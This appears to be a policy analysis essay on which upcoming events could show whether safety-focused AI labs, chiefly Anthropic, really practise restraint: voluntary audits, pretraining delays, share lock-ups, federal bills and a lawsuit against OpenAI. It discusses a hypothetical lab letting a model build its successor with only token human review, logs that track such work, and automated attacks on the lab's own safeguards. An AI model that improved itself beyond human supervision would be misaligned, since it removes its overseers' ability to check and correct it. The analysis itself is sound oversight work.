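The six companies that signed the Accord have until the end of December to form a team that monitors model safety, hire an outside auditor, and announce a roadmap for technical controls. By January 31 they should have minimum standards for those controls, and they will "aim to hold" a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the pledges are voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company can therefore meet the December deadline before any audit has begun.

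Anthropic may be able to meet much of the first deadline with people it already works with, so its compliance would be almost no evidence about its motives. The terms other companies give their auditors would be more informative. Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions, and if Meta or SpaceX gave an auditor the same freedom, that would be decent evidence for the influence claim, because no published deadline requires it.

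### Anthropic's decisions in January

In its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, a public list of safety goals, Anthropic promises either a framework for "targeting the pace of AI development" by January 15 or an explanation of why it decided against one. An explanation would meet the deadline, but it would mean the company had retreated from what its chief executive asked for in November. If Anthropic produces a framework, the important details will be how long the waiting period lasts, who can lengthen it, and whether small improvements to a model start a new one.

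Anthropic has a mixed record of meeting its own deadlines. In May it moved a deadline for research on extreme security from May 15 to September 30. In October it said it had "broadly achieved" the goal, although it had not focused on the physical security controls. That month it also retired its main alignment goal while it considered which goals work best. But it finished an automated system for attacking its own safeguards more than two months early, and the system matched or beat the best human attack in all 24 comparisons. Anthropic's board, trustees and full-time employees can judge this record better than the public can because they receive an unredacted roadmap.

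The pretraining decision will be harder to interpret because Anthropic will judge its own progress and extend the delay if it is not satisfied. It could publish a list of the unfinished security work before it decides, and let METR report which items the company had completed. Otherwise, outsiders will learn only whether training started by January 31 as planned.

The Straits Times also reports that Anthropic has postponed full internal deployment of a frontier model. The date all staff get that model may matter more than the date pretraining starts, because the model could speed up their research immediately.

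### Shareholders

Many of Anthropic's employees and early investors cannot sell all their shares yet. MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) reports from the prospectus that the lock-up ends for up to 303 million shares on each of December 15 and January 5, and for another 353 million on each of January 19 and February 2. The total of 1.3 billion exceeds the 1.127 billion shares sold in the offering, including the underwriters' option. Another 1.7 billion follow two trading days after the annual results. Extra supply tends to lower a share's price, so if Anthropic extended its training delay in mid-January and the shares fell, nobody could tell how much the delay had contributed.

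The lock-ups matter more for what employees say, because employees have a strong reason to keep quiet until they can sell their shares and less reason once they have sold. A few resignations in February would be normal at a company whose staff had just become rich. Specific accounts from people who no longer own shares would deserve more weight than praise or silence from people who do.

Anthropic classes itself as a "non-accelerated filer" on the cover of its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which gives it 90 days after the end of the year to file an annual report. The results will cover October to December, before the delayed model could have gone on sale, so they cannot show what the delay cost. Amodei's comments to investors about the next delay will be more useful than the revenue figure.

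Nasdaq requires a newly listed company to hold a shareholder meeting within a year of its first fiscal year-end, which for Anthropic means by the end of 2027. The founders control 50.1 percent of the votes on general matters, so they will win if they agree. But companies must publish the vote totals, so anyone can subtract the founders' votes to see how the other shareholders voted. Suppose every share votes and a director the founders support gets 70 percent. Only 19.9 points of that came from the other shareholders, who hold 49.9 percent of the votes, so about 40 percent of their votes went to that director. That would show discontent, and the founders' response would be a test of mission governance.

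### Congress and the California court

The FRONTIER Act will expire with the old Congress in early January, so its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Its requirements vary with the size of the developer and include incident reports, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Lori Trahan is expected to push again for independent evaluation, and also for a bill on companies' liability for harm, according to *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026), a Reuters report in Claims Journal. Congress needs two-thirds of both chambers to override a veto. It could also attach AI rules to a bill that has to pass every year. A lab would risk more by supporting such an amendment, because the amendment might become law.

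The definition of who must comply offers a precise test of whether Anthropic wants to be bound by federal law. In June, Anthropic (2026) proposed covering developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion on research. California's SB 53 sets the threshold at 10^26. Most of this year's Claude models fall below that, according to Anthropic's chief architect, so a federal bill with the same threshold might not cover them. If such a bill appears, Anthropic can pass the test by asking Congress to lower the threshold.

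Democrats will also be able to compel testimony. Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, wants AI executives to testify under oath. Committees could ask them when safety tests began and ended, or what changes their lobbyists requested. Answers with dates and documents, rather than general statements about responsibility, would give outsiders some of the evidence they now lack.

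California sued OpenAI on November 16, less than seven weeks after serving it with a subpoena, according to Xinhua. The case will now move more slowly. California's courts normally hold an initial scheduling conference within 180 days, and OpenAI may first ask the judge to dismiss the claims. A dismissal would concern the law on public nuisance and unfair competition, so it would reveal little about whether OpenAI was careful. The monitoring logs will be more informative once someone files them, perhaps in 2028.

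### Tests without a date

The hardest test would come when a safety-motivated lab has a model that can build its successor without human help. Amodei thinks it would be dangerous for any company to let a model do this. If the lab kept the model away from its research systems while a rival was close behind, that would be strong evidence that such labs show restraint. It would be equally strong evidence for critics if the lab let the model do the work and called a brief human review of the results supervision. Until a model has this ability, a promise not to use it shows very little. Only staff and embedded evaluators would see what the lab had done.

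The lab would also need the practical means to stop. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz complains that the 2026 policy dropped the provisions for keeping Anthropic physically able to pause, and worries that it will be unprepared as a result. The policy does call for central logs of AI development, which would help because an evaluator could use them to check which models had worked on their successors. The roadmap's target date for these logs is January 1.

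A rival might take a clear lead while Anthropic is voluntarily delaying. To avoid an argument later, "clear" could mean at least five points on the Epoch Capabilities Index for at least four weeks. Fable 5.2 led by five points in November, but only for about a week. Supporters would have their best evidence yet if Anthropic kept to its delay through such a period. Abandoning the delay would help critics less than they might expect, because a sincere lab might do the same. Karnofsky says that Anthropic always reserved the right to revise commitments that other developers did not match, though he accepts that it let people form a different impression. It would be more revealing if Anthropic also shortened its safety tests or dismissed its evaluators.

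If a safety-motivated lab has a serious accident, many people will overstate what it proves. Every lab that builds powerful agents will have some accidents, and a lab that looks hard for them will report more. How the lab finds out about an accident and what it stops doing afterwards are better evidence. OpenAI did badly at finding out about the Hugging Face attack. An accident could also change what is politically possible. Ed Mills, a policy analyst at the investment bank Raymond James, told Reuters that a crisis could build enough support to overcome the president's opposition to AI regulation.

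Finally, a lab might be able to block a rule that would bind it, for example because a few undecided legislators trust its judgment. Suppose a state bill with a 60-day waiting period has a 60 percent chance of passing, the lab's opposition would cut that to 20 percent, and the rule would cost the lab $2 billion. By not opposing the bill, the lab gives up $800 million on average (0.4 × $2 billion). No lab has publicly made a sacrifice like that for a law. Outsiders would see open opposition, but they could easily miss private lobbying.

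### When AI might fully automate AI research

Published forecasts differ by decades, partly because they are about different things.

| Forecast | Made | What it is about | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's roadmap | Current version October 2026 | AI fully automates the work of large, top research teams, "or otherwise dramatically" accelerates it | Plausible as soon as early 2027 |
| Amodei | January 2026 | AI autonomously builds the next generation | Perhaps early 2027 to early 2028 |
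| Altman | October 2025 | A "true automated AI researcher" at OpenAI | March 2028, as a goal |
| Kokotajlo | Late 2025 | Human-level AI | Around 2030 |
| 2,778 AI researchers, in a survey by Katja Grace and colleagues | Late 2023 | Machines outperform people at every task | 10% chance by 2027, 50% by 2047 |

Anthropic's forecast is the earliest but also the easiest to meet. The company told investors in November that it had reached its threshold for dramatic acceleration, so the second half of the forecast has arguably already come true. The survey covers the most demanding milestone, and the researchers answered it before reasoning models existed. Its later dates are probably too late, although the researchers took an early date seriously enough to give the milestone a 10 percent chance by 2027.

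Most of these forecasts give a single date or a narrow period, which makes them look more certain than they are. Lifland expects a 60- to 90-day wait to gain about two months, which is small compared with the differences between the dates in the table.

### The timing problem

The tests that reveal most about a lab come late, because a lab has the most to lose by holding back when its AI is about to transform research. Using the earlier illustrative numbers, an undecided observer's belief in a lab's restraint falls only from 50 to 45 percent if the lab never halts for a year, but to 17 percent if it carries on after its safeguards fail on a dangerous model. A legislator who waited for belief to fall below 25 percent before acting would need six independent results of the weaker kind or one of the stronger kind, and the stronger result might arrive in the same month as the danger.

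Laws also take time. California's SB 53 came into force about a year after it was introduced. If the next law takes as long, evidence has to be public about a year before full automation for that law to come into force in time.

| Full automation arrives | Evidence must be public by | Dated tests that would come in time |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2027 | Early 2026 | None |
| March 2028 | March 2027 | Those up to Anthropic's annual results |
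| 2030 | 2029 | All of them |

Other responses are quicker. An employee can resign in a day, and OpenAI paused part of its training within weeks of the Hugging Face attack. But a company can replace the few employees who resign, and a voluntary pause depends on the people whose conduct is in question. Lifland thinks an agreement with China is likely to be necessary, because the slowdown he wants would last far longer than America's lead. Such an agreement would probably take longer than a state law. He favours an early pause, without waiting for any of these results. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, so for him it makes more sense to keep building and checking.

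The same disagreement affects the choice between two kinds of law. Amodei prefers to block models that are too capable for their safeguards, which works only if evaluators identify those models in time. Lifland prefers to cap the computation companies use for AI research. A cap has the drawback of slowing careful labs along with careless ones, but it wouldn't require anyone to find out first which labs were careful.
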